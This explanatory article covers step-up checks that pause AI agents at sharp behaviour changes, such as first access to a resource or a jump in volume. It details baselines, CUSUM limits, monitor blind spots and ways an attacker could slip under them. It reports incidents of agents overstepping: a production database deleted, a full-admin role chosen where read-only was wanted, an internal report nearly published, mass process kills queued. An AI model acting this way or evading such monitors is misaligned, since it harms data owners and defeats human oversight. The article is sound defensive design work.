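# Step-up checks for AI agents when their behaviour changes sharply

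## What a step-up check is and why it is tied to change

A step-up check is an extra check that an AI agent must pass when its behaviour changes in a risky way. Routine work goes ahead without interruption. For example, an agent that has opened a hundred ordinary files in a morning might have to wait for approval before it opens its first confidential one. The idea comes from login security, and several widely used AI products adopted versions of it during 2026.

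An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as running commands, reading files or sending messages. For each action, the model writes a tool call, which is text that specifies the operation and its exact arguments (which file, which recipient, how many records). Ordinary software then performs the operation. Because the call is written before the operation runs, other software can inspect it first and hold it back.

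An AI agent in a company's accounts-payable office might read invoices, look up the supplier behind each one and prepare the payments. To reach the company's files and databases, it presents a credential, often an access token, which is a string of characters that grants access to whoever holds it.

Permissions and a sandbox usually limit what such an agent can do. Permissions determine which tool calls may run and which must wait for someone's approval. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent may act without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, typically confines it to its working folder with the network switched off, while a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the same division. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the mode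 determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. For the accounts-payable agent, a sensible sandbox might contain the invoice folder and a list of draft payments, but give no access to the bank.

### Asking about everything, or about nothing

The simplest policy is to ask a person about every action. It has an obvious cost in friction, meaning the delay, attention and lost work that a check takes up. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe a programmer who tells Claude Code to reorganise a program's login module and then faces dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and outside request. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI model that drives these agents.)

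A less obvious drawback is approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when they have to approve many requests. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the prompts stop very little. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands.

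People also look for ways to avoid repeated checks. The US standards agency NIST noticed this with passwords and security keys long before agents became common. Its *Session Management* favours a lasting session over repeated authentication, because the nuisance gives people a reason to find workarounds. With agents, the workaround is often to have them ask about nothing. Codex has one setting in which it never stops for approval and another that removes the sandbox. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

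Under that policy, nothing stops a mistake before it does damage. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a running service, during what was supposed to be development work. No attacker was needed, and Wang and colleagues trace the loss to an overly broad sandbox that let the agent write to live systems.

In *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services also concludes that uniform oversight either slows routine work severely or lets a serious action through. It recommends sorting actions by their impact and by how easily someone can undo them, so that some run freely, some run while an operator gets a notice, and some wait for approval.

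### Checking at transitions

A step-up system adds change as a criterion in that sorting. It leaves the agent alone while its work resembles its earlier work, and checks it at a transition, a point where its next action differs sharply from what it has done so far. The baseline is the record of normal behaviour against which the system measures change. The trigger is the rule or measurement that identifies a transition and prompts a check.

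Suppose the accounts-payable agent has worked for some weeks and has a settled baseline, then opens the payroll folder for the first time. Its credential may well allow this, since finance departments often share a drive, and there may be a good reason, such as an employee's expense claim that looked like an invoice. But the agent may also be following an instruction that a fraudster hid in the text of an invoice, an attack called prompt injection.

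On another day the agent exports 4,000 supplier records instead of its usual 20. It has permission to read all of them. The export could be part of a year-end reconciliation or a theft of the whole supplier list.

Later still, a payment draft fails with a permission error, and the agent requests an administrator role, which would fix the error but also remove almost every other limit on the agent. In a similar case at Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

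All three transitions have innocent explanations, so any trigger sensitive enough to catch the harmful versions will also fire on harmless ones. A false alarm is a check or block on a harmless action, and a miss is a harmful action that goes through unchecked or that a reviewer approves. *Control 1.23*, an entry in an unofficial catalogue of AI controls for financial firms, calls for fresh proof of identity when an agent tries to make a financial transaction, export data or access restricted information. These are much the same moments as in the accounts-payable example.

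Step-up checks rest on the assumption that most of an agent's actions are routine and that harm comes mainly from the few that are not. The first part of this assumption has decent evidence. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, their own company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone; with an automated reviewer, three did. They call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the setup. The second part is harder to support, because an agent can do damage inside its sandbox or through a series of small steps that each look ordinary.

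### Where the idea comes from

Websites faced the same choice with passwords. Criminals hold huge lists of stolen passwords, so a correct one is weak proof of identity, yet few people will put up with a second proof at every login. Risk-based login is a compromise that asks for the second proof only when a login looks risky. Several large services had it by 2020. That year, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth studied eight popular sites in *Is This Really You?*, working from the outside because the companies did not disclose how their systems worked.

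The method is simple enough to write down. The service records features of each login, such as the network address and the browser, and compares them with the user's own history. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, used a formula that multiplies one ratio for each feature:

risk = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)]

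Here p(x₁) is the share of all logins that show the value x₁, such as a particular browser, and p(x₁ | user) is the share of this user's legitimate logins that show it. The last ratio compares how likely attackers are to pick this account with the account's share of all logins. In an invented example, if a browser appears in 2% of all logins and 80% of Anna's, it contributes a factor of 0.025 and lowers her risk. If it appears in only 0.1% of hers, it contributes a factor of 20 and raises her risk, because the browser is unusual for her.

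The service then sets a threshold. Anna's password is enough below it, but above it she may have to confirm her email address, or the service may block the attempt. If the threshold is too low, every login needs extra proof; if it is too high, none does and every attack passes. The two simple policies for agents correspond to these extremes, which login engineers already knew about.

Wiefling and colleagues tested a system that asks for extra proof at only some logins, using 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service run by the telecommunications company Telenor, where two of the four researchers worked. The system seldom asked for extra proof, even when they configured it to block more than 99% of attacks in which the attacker had the right password and imitated part of the victim's usual login setting.

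Step-up authentication applies the same idea after login, to a single request. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, standardised it for OAuth, the common system by which one application gets access to a user's data in another. When an application sends a request with a valid token, the server can refuse it and return a challenge specifying how strong or how recent the user's proof of identity must be. The user signs in again to meet that requirement, the login server issues a new token, and the application repeats the request. In their example, an online shop requires stronger proof when a purchase exceeds some amount, even though the shopper's token is still valid.

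### What carries over to agents

The scheme's efficiency carries over to agents, and so do some of its mechanisms. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a "Step-Up Authorization Flow" with the same sequence of refusal, challenge, new token and retry. However, the agent's software uses this flow to obtain wider permission.

That difference matters because a login check establishes only who is there. A fingerprint helps if a stranger might have Anna's password. But the accounts-payable agent that exports 4,000 records is the right agent with the right credential. No proof of identity will show whether the company wants the export, so a person or a system has to examine the action itself. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) points out that a harmless read and the deletion of a whole environment arrive with the same token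 and the same level of trust.

Fresh proof from a human is still useful for showing that a person is present and takes responsibility for what comes next. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) says that the Model Context Protocol has no standard way to request this. It describes a hypothetical agent that is refused because nobody is at the keyboard, mistakes the refusal for a lack of permission and obtains a broader role. The agent then gains power just when no one is watching. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. NIST has no such interest, but it also forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present.

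Agents also work much faster than people. Okta, another seller of identity software, says an agent performs 5,000 operations a minute, compared with 50 for a typical application. Even if the true rate were a hundredth of that, a person who took thirty seconds to review each request would delay 25 actions each time.

A departure from habit is also weaker evidence that something is wrong for an agent than for a person. Most people rarely change their phone or their city, so a login from a new device in a new country is informative, but an agent's work can change completely with its next instruction.

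### How far products had gone by 2026

The broadest count comes from the paper by Wang and colleagues, posted in May 2026. They examined 59 academic papers, 21 deployed agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April. Fifteen of the 21 systems had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses until a person allows an action. Sixteen let users set limits on what the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules for it.

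Risk-adaptive screening lets low-risk actions through and interrupts only for high-risk ones. By one account, it was regrettably "academic with zero production adoption", even though a research prototype named RTBAS had stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

Even then, the survey's count of zero left out some close cases. According to its appendix, Codex approximated the method by asking for approval only at the edge of the sandbox, and the code editor Cursor paused for high-risk actions. Anthropic had also released a preview of a similar feature in March, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents as a middle path between constant approval requests and none. The survey relied on public documentation, which may leave out what companies do internally.

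Product changes since then have made the finding out of date. OpenAI released its automated review for Codex in April. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users on 22 May and released a reviewed mode as the recommended default a week later. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August, and has since extended it to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The data company Snowflake has a preview mode that, according to its *Permission modes*, interrupts only when an action "looks risky or doesn't match your intent".

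In Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, an automated reviewer now judges the agent's proposed action first. The reviewer is a separate AI model that can approve or refuse the action. This weakens one argument in the survey, which treated the fact that no such systems were on the market as evidence that human approval was indispensable. The survey also argues that a short instruction leaves out things only the user knows, and that argument doesn't depend on which products companies sell.

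Not all of these products are strictly step-up systems. Claude Code's reviewer compares an action with the user's request and with trusted places, such as the working folder and the code repositories that were present when the session began. Together these form a kind of baseline, though a cruder one than Anna's login history.

### From trigger to grant

A step-up system has four stages: trigger, decision, check and grant. When the accounts-payable agent tries to export 4,000 records, the volume sets off a trigger. A decision rule then determines whether the change justifies an interruption, and might let the export through if the finance team had scheduled a reconciliation for that day. Otherwise, an automated reviewer or a finance manager checks which records the agent is trying to export and where they are going. Approval creates a grant, which is a permission with a scope and an expiry,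 for example for this one export to this one destination until the evening. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. After a session-wide approval, the next export of 4,000 records may go through without a check. A bypass is any route by which work continues without the intended check, whether a person, an agent or an attacker takes it. AWS advises against grants that cover every future operation of a type, because they remove human oversight from all of those operations.

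## First access as a trigger: new resources, recipients and destinations

The simplest trigger for a step-up check is an agent using something for the first time. That can be a resource, such as a folder or a database table; a recipient, such as an email address or a bank account; or a destination outside the company, usually a web domain. A first-access trigger would have fired when the accounts-payable agent opened the payroll folder after weeks of handling invoices, whatever its reason for doing so.

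Security teams already monitor people and machines this way. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of automated attack detection, describes measuring the novelty of a pair made up of an identity, such as an employee or a piece of software, and something it uses. A pair is novel if the system never recorded it during a learning period. For software, the study's examples include a new outbound destination and a new reader of a dataset.

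Behaviour-based detection can reveal an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. The study calls it the only way to do so, which is too strong for agents, because a reviewer can also read the proposed action and compare it with what the user asked for. But looking up a pair is fast and takes little compute, so a system can do it for every tool call.

### From a tool call to an alarm

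When an agent calls a tool to open the payroll folder, for example, the system first logs the attempt, including the agent, the session, the user, and whether the call would read or change something. With a simple file-reading tool, the target appears in the arguments. The target is harder to find when the agent writes and runs a short program, because the tool call may show only the program's name while the program opens forty files. A log kept by the file server, or by the proxy that handles outside requests, records what the program tried to reach. Codex can export some such events, including each request that its network proxy allows or denies (OpenAI, 2026).

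The system then looks for the pair of agent and folder in the baseline and does nothing if the pair is there. If the pair is missing, the system looks up how sensitive the folder is, since an agent that opens a new folder of product photos doesn't need anyone's attention. The simplest rule triggers a step-up check when the pair is new and the resource is at or above a chosen level of sensitivity.

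This only works if someone has already labelled payroll as sensitive. Unlabelled resources need a default, which matters most for outside destinations because no company has a label for every web domain. The safer default is to treat an unknown domain as sensitive until someone has reviewed it.

The last step is to update the baseline, which should record only accesses that were approved and went ahead. If it also recorded refused attempts, the agent could get into the payroll folder by trying twice.

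### What "first" means

The accounts-payable agent opens a new invoice every few minutes, so if each file counts as a separate resource, almost everything it does is a first access and the trigger is useless. Treating the whole shared drive as one resource means the trigger won't fire when the agent first opens payroll files, because it has already used the drive. Tracking access by folder, table or domain is usually a workable compromise, though the trigger will then miss the first access to a confidential file in a folder the agent already uses.

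*Runtime Intent Drift*, the security company Aurva's proposed design for its own monitoring product, sets a ceiling on the number of distinct values in each category of behaviour. A category that reaches the ceiling stops producing novelty findings, because they would be too noisy. This reduces alarms, but it also turns off the trigger where the agent's behaviour is most varied.

The rule must also specify whose first access counts. The strictest choice is to count only access within the current session. If an agent opened payroll in March, with approval, to settle an expense claim, the trigger fires again when it opens payroll in a new session in April. This is useful if an April invoice contains a fraudster's hidden instruction. The drawback is that ordinary resources count as new in every session, unless the session starts with a list of trusted places, as Claude Code's does. The rule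 is also weaker in long sessions, because once someone has approved payroll access at nine o'clock, an injected instruction at three can send the agent back there without a check.

If "first" means the first time for this agent, the system keeps its records between sessions and triggers checks much less often. But an agent that opened payroll for an expense claim in March can then open it in April for any purpose without triggering the check. If the agent serves several people, it may also open the legal department's folder for a sales trainee without a check because it has already opened it for a lawyer. Recording the user alongside the agent and the folder fixes that, but more accesses then count as first accesses.

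A developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or credential. The baseline then describes the behaviour of a model that is no longer running. A company can start a new baseline with each model version, so that someone reviews how the new model handles payroll even though the old one was approved to use it. If ten of the agent's 200 familiar resources were sensitive, and only those required a check on first access, the update would cause up to ten extra checks. However, new instructions or a new tool can change an agent's behaviour just as much, and a baseline tied only to the model version would not reset after those changes.

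Pooling the access histories of all agents in the same role produces the fewest alarms, because the trigger fires only when none of them has used the resource before. But agents in one role often have separate territories. If the agent for the Lyon office opens the Hamburg office's supplier files, the trigger doesn't fire, because the Hamburg agent opens them every day. One careless approval also makes a resource count as familiar for the whole group.

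*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* mixes these choices, looking for datasets and destinations that are new to one identity but programs that are new to the entire fleet of machines. This makes sense because a program that has never run anywhere in the company is odd on any machine, while a dataset can be routine for one identity and strange for another. A company could similarly pool its agents' records for ordinary folders but require a fresh check in each session for payroll.

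An agent's familiarity with a resource also needs to expire. Otherwise, the baseline keeps growing and will include folders that the agent needed once, two years ago. If familiarity expires 30 days after the last use, the trigger fires every time the agent returns to the quarterly tax folder. Those four prompts a year are worthwhile if the folder is sensitive but pointless otherwise, so it is reasonable to let familiarity with sensitive resources lapse sooner.

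The person who handles an alarm can help decide this. Microsoft's identity-protection service for agents gives administrators two ways to clear a harmless alert. "Confirm safe" makes the system avoid flagging similar activity in future, while "Dismiss risk" clears the alert but lets the system flag the same activity again. "Dismiss risk" is the better choice for the expense claim in March, because the claim was a good reason to open payroll once.

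### Estimating the number of prompts

A company can estimate how often the trigger will fire before switching it on, using nothing but the agent's log. Let N be the number of accesses in the log, and N1 the number of resources that appear in it exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a formula in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing, now called the Good-Turing formula:

chance that the next access is new ≈ N1 / N

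It works because each access in the log, had it arrived last, would have been a first access only if its resource appeared nowhere else. This is true of exactly N1 of the N accesses.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 accesses and 30 resources that appear only once. The chance that the next access is to a new resource is 30/1,000, or 3%. At 2,000 accesses a day, a trigger that fires on every new resource would produce about 60 prompts, or one every eight minutes of a working day. Few people would still be reading the prompts carefully by the sixtieth. If only 5% of the new resources are sensitive, restricting the trigger to those would leave about three prompts a day.

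Three checks a day is manageable for one agent, but someone who supervises twenty such agents is back at 60. The 5% must also be the share among *new* resources. If the agent's usual folders are mostly harmless and the rest of the company's data is not, a share calculated from all the resources in its log will be too low.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 one-off resources. It can easily be wrong by a fifth in either direction, a range of 48 to 72 prompts. It also tends to be too high over a whole day if the agent works with a fixed set of folders, because each new folder the agent opens leaves one fewer to discover later.

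The company can use the same calculation to compare different meanings of "first". Suppose ten agents in the same role have a pooled log of 20,000 accesses, in which 100 resources appear only once. The chance that the next access is new to the whole group is 0.5%, so each agent would cause about ten prompts a day instead of 60, before any filter for sensitivity. The company can then decide whether about 50 fewer daily prompts per agent are worth the blind spot about Lyon and Hamburg.

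The formula treats accesses as random draws from a fixed mix, but an agent's work changes. On the first day of a new project, it might open fifty unfamiliar folders before lunch and none for the rest of the week. The weekly average could still be right, but someone would have to answer all the prompts in one morning. If the agent moves to another department, the old log is no guide. A simple test is to apply the formula to the first half of the log and compare its prediction with the number of new resources that appeared at the start of the second half.

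The 3% is a forecast of how often the trigger will fire in normal use, so nearly all of those prompts will be false alarms. The formula doesn't measure danger, because an attacker chooses a target rather than drawing it at random from the agent's usual work.

### Agents without a baseline

Everything is a first access for a new agent, so novelty alone cannot distinguish payroll from the invoice folder. The usual remedy is a learning period, when the system records behaviour without acting on it. Aurva proposes using a baseline only after it covers seven complete days and at least 20 relevant events, spread over at least three different hours. The company acknowledges that a week is too short to show weekly or seasonal patterns, and its prototype treats every baseline as ready.

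Twenty events are very few for a learning period. If eight of the 20 involve resources that appear only once, the Good-Turing formula gives a 40% chance that the next access is new, and a trigger that fires that often doesn't pick out unusual behaviour. It might be better to end the learning period when this estimate, N1/N, has fallen to a level the company can accept. A busy agent with narrow duties could reach that level in a day, but one that does odd jobs for a whole office might never reach it, in which case first access is probably the wrong trigger.

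A more serious weakness of a learning period is that whatever happens during it becomes normal. If the new agent reads payroll every day of its first week because someone configured it badly, payroll access will be part of its baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, names "baseline normalisation" as a weakness of older machine-learning methods that rely on historical data.

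Borrowing a baseline from agents in the same role avoids the wait. The new accounts-payable agent would start with the folders and suppliers that its peers use, and the trigger would work from the first hour. The borrowed record may be too permissive, though, since it includes every unusual access that anyone approved for one of the peers. If the new agent runs on a different model, the peers' habits are also a weaker guide to what it will do.

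The cautious alternative is to start with tight limits. The agent can use the invoice folder and the list of draft payments but needs approval for everything else, and each approval widens its baseline a little. Most of the interruptions then come in the first few days, when people are probably watching the agent anyway. Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. The agent would borrow its peers' baseline for ordinary resources and start with no baseline for sensitive ones. This would also suit an updated agent, which could keep its old record of using invoice folders while its next use of payroll is treated as a first access.

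A monitoring system can also watch a sensitive resource without knowing anything about the agent, by keeping a baseline of which identities normally use that resource. If three identities normally read the payroll folder, a fourth is unusual whether it has been working for a year or an hour. These lists are short and don't change much, so they are easy to keep for the few folders that matter most.

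### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft Entra manages sign-ins and access for people and software. Its ID Protection service now also covers agents that use Microsoft's platform for agent identities. According to Microsoft, the service establishes a baseline of each agent's normal activity and monitors for departures from it. In May 2026 the documentation listed six detections.

| Detection | What sets it off |
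|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources that it does not usually access |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach a resource without authorisation and fails |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already under suspicion |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
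| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft |

Unfamiliar resource access is a first-access trigger, or close to one, since "does not usually access" may include resources that the agent has used once or twice. But all six detections were offline, meaning that the service makes them after the event. Microsoft says that offline detections in ID Protection generally can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, while real-time detections take five to ten minutes. If the same delay applies to agents, one that makes 2,000 accesses a day could make another 4,000 before its access to the payroll folder appears in a report.

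A detection also does not block an agent by itself. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* explains that a separate access policy has to act on the agent's risk level, which the service assesses each time the agent requests a token. Without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep operating indefinitely even after the service has flagged it. Microsoft supplies one policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. Customers who also want to block medium-risk agents must add their own, and they need a parallel policy for "agent users", a type of agent account with its own mailbox and calendar.

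The same guide rates the impact on users as low because the policy blocks only agents with anomalous behaviour and leaves "legitimate agents" unaffected. But an agent that opens a new folder because its owner asked it to is both legitimate and anomalous, and the only available response is to block it. The May version of the service therefore raises an alert and may then block the agent, but it does not pause the agent's access to the payroll folder while somebody checks.

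Microsoft has since announced something closer to a step-up check. In *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, published by GeekWire on 19 October, Bishop (2026) reported that new features would assess each agent's risk and could stop it from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), the risk score updates while the agent works and draws on signals about data, devices and networks as well as identity. Microsoft's posts gave no release date, but GeekWire described the features as in private preview, with wider availability planned for the company's Ignite conference in November. Even if the score updates quickly, a system that notices an unfamiliar access only afterwards can restrict the agent's next action but cannot undo the read.

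### Unfamiliar web destinations

OpenAI applies this trigger in real time to its own use of Codex. OpenAI says its network policy allows destinations the company expects, blocks some it does not want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample settings allow OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page, and block pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text.

The policy has no learning period. "Unfamiliar" means that the domain is on neither list, so a new agent has the same protection as an old one and cannot make a domain familiar by using it. Someone has to maintain the lists, and broad entries can undo the protection. Allowing every address under openai.com is reasonable, but a similar entry for a hosting company would allow any site that a stranger has rented there.

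OpenAI also reduces how often Codex needs to connect to unfamiliar domains. Its settings restrict Codex's web search to OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so Codex can read about a programming error without connecting to a new site. The company uses its logs to see how often the network controls block or prompt and where they need adjustment, but its post gives no figures.

One incident at Anthropic illustrates why destinations deserve this attention. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have exposed an internal document. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer in Claude Code denied this and asked the user what to do next. Claude was trying to finish its task, and no attacker was involved.

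The reviewer caught this by judging the action, but a first-access trigger might have missed it. The domain would have been new if Claude had never used the site, but programmers use code-sharing sites all day, so a baseline of domains might well have listed it as familiar. The same domain can host both a team's private code and pages that anyone can read. OpenAI's rule has the same gap for any site on its allowed list, though it would have stopped an attempt to use Pastebin.

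Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether a shared repository is public, private or trusted before Claude sends code to it. A first-access trigger could similarly record each destination's visibility along with its domain, so that a private repository and a public page on the same site count as two destinations. It could also record the kind of data sent to each destination. The first internal report sent to a public page would then count as new, even if the agent had published open-source code there many times.

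### Harm through familiar resources

However "first" is defined, a first-access trigger won't catch an agent that does damage using resources and recipients it regularly works with. For example, the accounts-payable agent could delete half of the supplier table that it updates each morning, or email a confidential price list to a supplier it writes to every week.

Attackers can exploit first-access checks. *From Noise to Signal* cites research on mimicry attacks, in which malicious activity gets past an anomaly detector because it resembles normal operations. An attacker could also make a resource familiar beforehand, for instance by getting the agent to open payroll for a plausible, harmless reason. Once someone approves that request, the agent can open payroll again without approval until it no longer counts as familiar.

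Finer categories catch some of these cases. If a fraudster persuades the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier is familiar but the account number is new, so a trigger that tracks account numbers will fire. Finer categories may still miss the export of 4,000 supplier records, where the number of records may be the only unusual feature. The agent reads that table every day and may save the file to its usual folder.

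## Sudden jumps in volume as a trigger

A volume trigger counts an agent's actions over a period and prompts a check when the count is far above normal, as with the export of 4,000 supplier records.

### What to count, and over what period

Tool calls are the easiest thing to count, but the amount of work done in each call varies widely. An agent can export 4,000 records in one call or read 20 invoices in 20 calls, so a count of calls would make reading the invoices look like the bigger event. Microsoft's sign-in spike detection for agents has a similar limitation, because an agent can do any amount of work after a single sign-in.

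It is usually better to count volume in units of the possible harm, such as records for data theft, money for payments, and affected machines for commands that manage computers. Bytes are a fallback when the system can't tell one record from another, but a list of 4,000 bank account numbers can take up less space than one scanned invoice. The accounts-payable agent probably needs at least two counters, one for exported records and one for the money in its payment drafts, because either could jump without the other.

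The count also has to cover some period of time. Counting over a short period detects a burst quickly, while counting over a long one can detect a modest excess that continues all day. If the period restarts on the hour, the agent can export 33 records at 9:59 and another 33 at 10:01 without either hour's total looking unusual. A sliding window, which always covers the last 60 minutes, would count all 66 together. The count can instead include everything since the last check, however long ago that was.

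### Three ways to detect a jump

The simplest detector is a fixed limit, such as 100 records an hour. It needs no baseline, so it works on an agent's first day. But the limit has to be high enough to allow the busiest legitimate hour, so an agent that normally exports 20 records an hour could export 80 an hour all week without reaching it.

A tighter limit takes account of how much the agent's hourly counts normally vary. Suppose the agent works day and night and exports an average of 20 records an hour. If the exports happen independently and at random, the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then √20, or about 4.5. A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the mean:

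limit = 20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

In normal work, about 0.27% of hours will reach 34 records and set off a false alarm. A single agent will set one off roughly every 15 days, and someone who supervises twenty agents will get more than one a day.

This detector considers each hour separately, so an agent that exports exactly 33 records every hour never sets it off, even though it is moving 65% more data than usual. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess forward from one hour to the next:

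S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of records in hour t, and S is a running tally that starts at zero. Each hour the detector adds the new count and subtracts an allowance, k. In normal hours the allowance is usually larger than the count, so the tally falls back towards zero, but never below it. The detector fires when the tally exceeds a threshold, h.

The allowance depends on the size of the change that the detector should find. For Poisson counts, the best value for detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio:

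k = (40 − 20) / ln(40/20) ≈ 28.85

A steady 33 records an hour adds 4.15 to the tally each hour. The tally is 12.45 after three hours and 16.60 after four, so with the threshold h set at 15, the detector fires in the fourth hour.

If the agent exports a steady 28 records an hour, the count is always below the allowance, so the tally stays at zero and the hourly limit doesn't fire either. But over a day the agent exports 672 records instead of 480. A limit on the daily total can catch this. With the same margin of three standard deviations, that limit would be 480 + 3 × √480, or about 546 records.

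| Steady rate per hour | Hourly limit (33.4) fires | CUSUM (k = 28.85, h = 15) fires | Daily limit (546) fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Never | Never | In hour 20 |
| 33 | Never | In hour 4 | In hour 17 |
| 40 | In hour 1 | In hour 2 | In hour 14 |

Real work is less regular than this. If the agent's exports varied at random around an average of 28 an hour, about one hour in seven would exceed the hourly limit. The blind spots in the table matter mainly when exports run at a steady pace, as they might with a scheduled job or an attacker who knows the limit and splits the work to stay under it.

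In theory, the CUSUM is sensitive without raising many false alarms. With these settings, a bound that the mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 implies an average of at least 2¹⁵ hours, or more than three and a half years, between false alarms. A daily limit of 546 would give a false alarm less than once a year. A company could therefore run all three detectors together, and most of the false alarms would come from the simple hourly limit.

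### Uneven work

Those rates depend on the Poisson assumption, which is often wrong for agents because they tend to work in batches. Suppose the agent exports records four at a time, averaging five batches an hour. The mean is still 20 records, but the variance is now 80, four times the mean. The standard deviation rises to about 8.9 and the three-standard-deviation limit to about 46.8. A doubling to a steady 40 records an hour would have exceeded the earlier hourly limit at once, but now goes undetected.

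The CUSUM also slows down. To keep the same protection against false alarms, its threshold h has to rise from 15 records to 15 batches, which makes h 60. A steady 33 records an hour then triggers it in the fifteenth hour instead of the fourth. The daily limit is less affected. It rises to about 611 records, and an agent that exports 28 an hour still exceeds it before midnight.

A company that keeps the original settings for batched work will get many more false alarms. Before choosing any limits, it should compare the variance of its agent's hourly counts with their mean. If the variance is much larger, counting batches may give a steadier baseline than counting records, as long as there is also a limit on batch size.

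### Counting the targets before a command runs

All of these detectors can trigger too late if they count only finished work. The export of 4,000 records would exceed every limit in the table, but the data would already be in the file.

A single action can have very large effects, as an incident inside Anthropic shows. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have stopped running training jobs that used hundreds of graphics processors. The company's automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A detector that looked only at past activity could not have caught them, because no pod had yet lost a process.

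Anthropic doesn't say that the reviewer counted the pods, and a model can often recognise a destructive command without a number. But the number can matter for a command that stops every process with a certain name, which is routine if it matches one stuck process and disastrous if it matches two thousand.

The system can count how many targets a command would affect by first running only the part that selects them, as a search that changes nothing. It adds the count to the agent's total for the period and holds the command if the sum is over the limit. Before a database deletion, for example, it would count the rows that meet the condition. The system should also add up queued actions, since a hundred deletions of five machines each do as much damage as one deletion of 500.

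An approval can go out of date before the command runs. If someone approves a command that matches three pods and forty more match it a minute later, the person did not agree to act on those forty. It is safer to run the command on the exact list that the system counted, without repeating the search.

Some programs choose their targets while they run, so no one can count the targets beforehand. The system can treat an unknown number as too large and ask for a check. Alternatively, the database or cluster can enforce its own cap, for example by stopping after 50 deletions until someone approves more. The cap limits the damage, though the first 50 items may still be lost.

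Counting targets also misses indirect effects. A shared settings file is one target even if two thousand programs fail without it, so the reviewer needs to know what the targets are as well as how many there are. Anthropic has added such a check for code. Its reviewer now sees a repository's current state before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, because the same command can do no harm or destroy a day's work, depending on the folder.

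### How European payment rules limit unchecked spending

Banks in the EU have worked with cumulative limits since September 2019. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) governs strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Online payments normally need it, but the regulation lets banks and other payment providers skip it in certain cases.

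One exemption from strong authentication covers online payments of up to €30. It lapses once the customer's earlier payments since the last strong authentication exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which test the provider applies. The current payment doesn't count towards either limit, so a customer could spend up to €130 under the first test, or €180 under the second, before having to authenticate again. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 for a single payment and either €150 or five payments since the last strong authentication.

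The €100 rule works like a CUSUM with an allowance of zero. Only a successful check reduces the tally, so nobody can avoid the rule by going slowly, but normal spending eventually triggers it too. If the accounts-payable agent needed a check after every 500 exported records, its ordinary work would trigger one about every 25 hours. At 28 records an hour, the check would come after about 18 hours. These checks would add a modest amount of friction and limit how much can leave the company between them.

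The limits leave open whose payments count towards the same total. The European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* records a bank asking the authority whether an account holder and the people authorised to use the account share one limit, and whether card payments and transfers count together. A company with ten agents also has to decide whether they share one limit. If each agent has a separate limit of 500 records, the ten could export 5,000 between them without a check.

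Another exemption covers payments to payees on a customer's trusted list. The customer must pass strong authentication to create or change the list, but payments can then go through without a further check. The regulation sets no maximum amount for these payments, though providers must still monitor them for fraud. A list of approved suppliers could work similarly for an agent, preferably with a limit on the amount.

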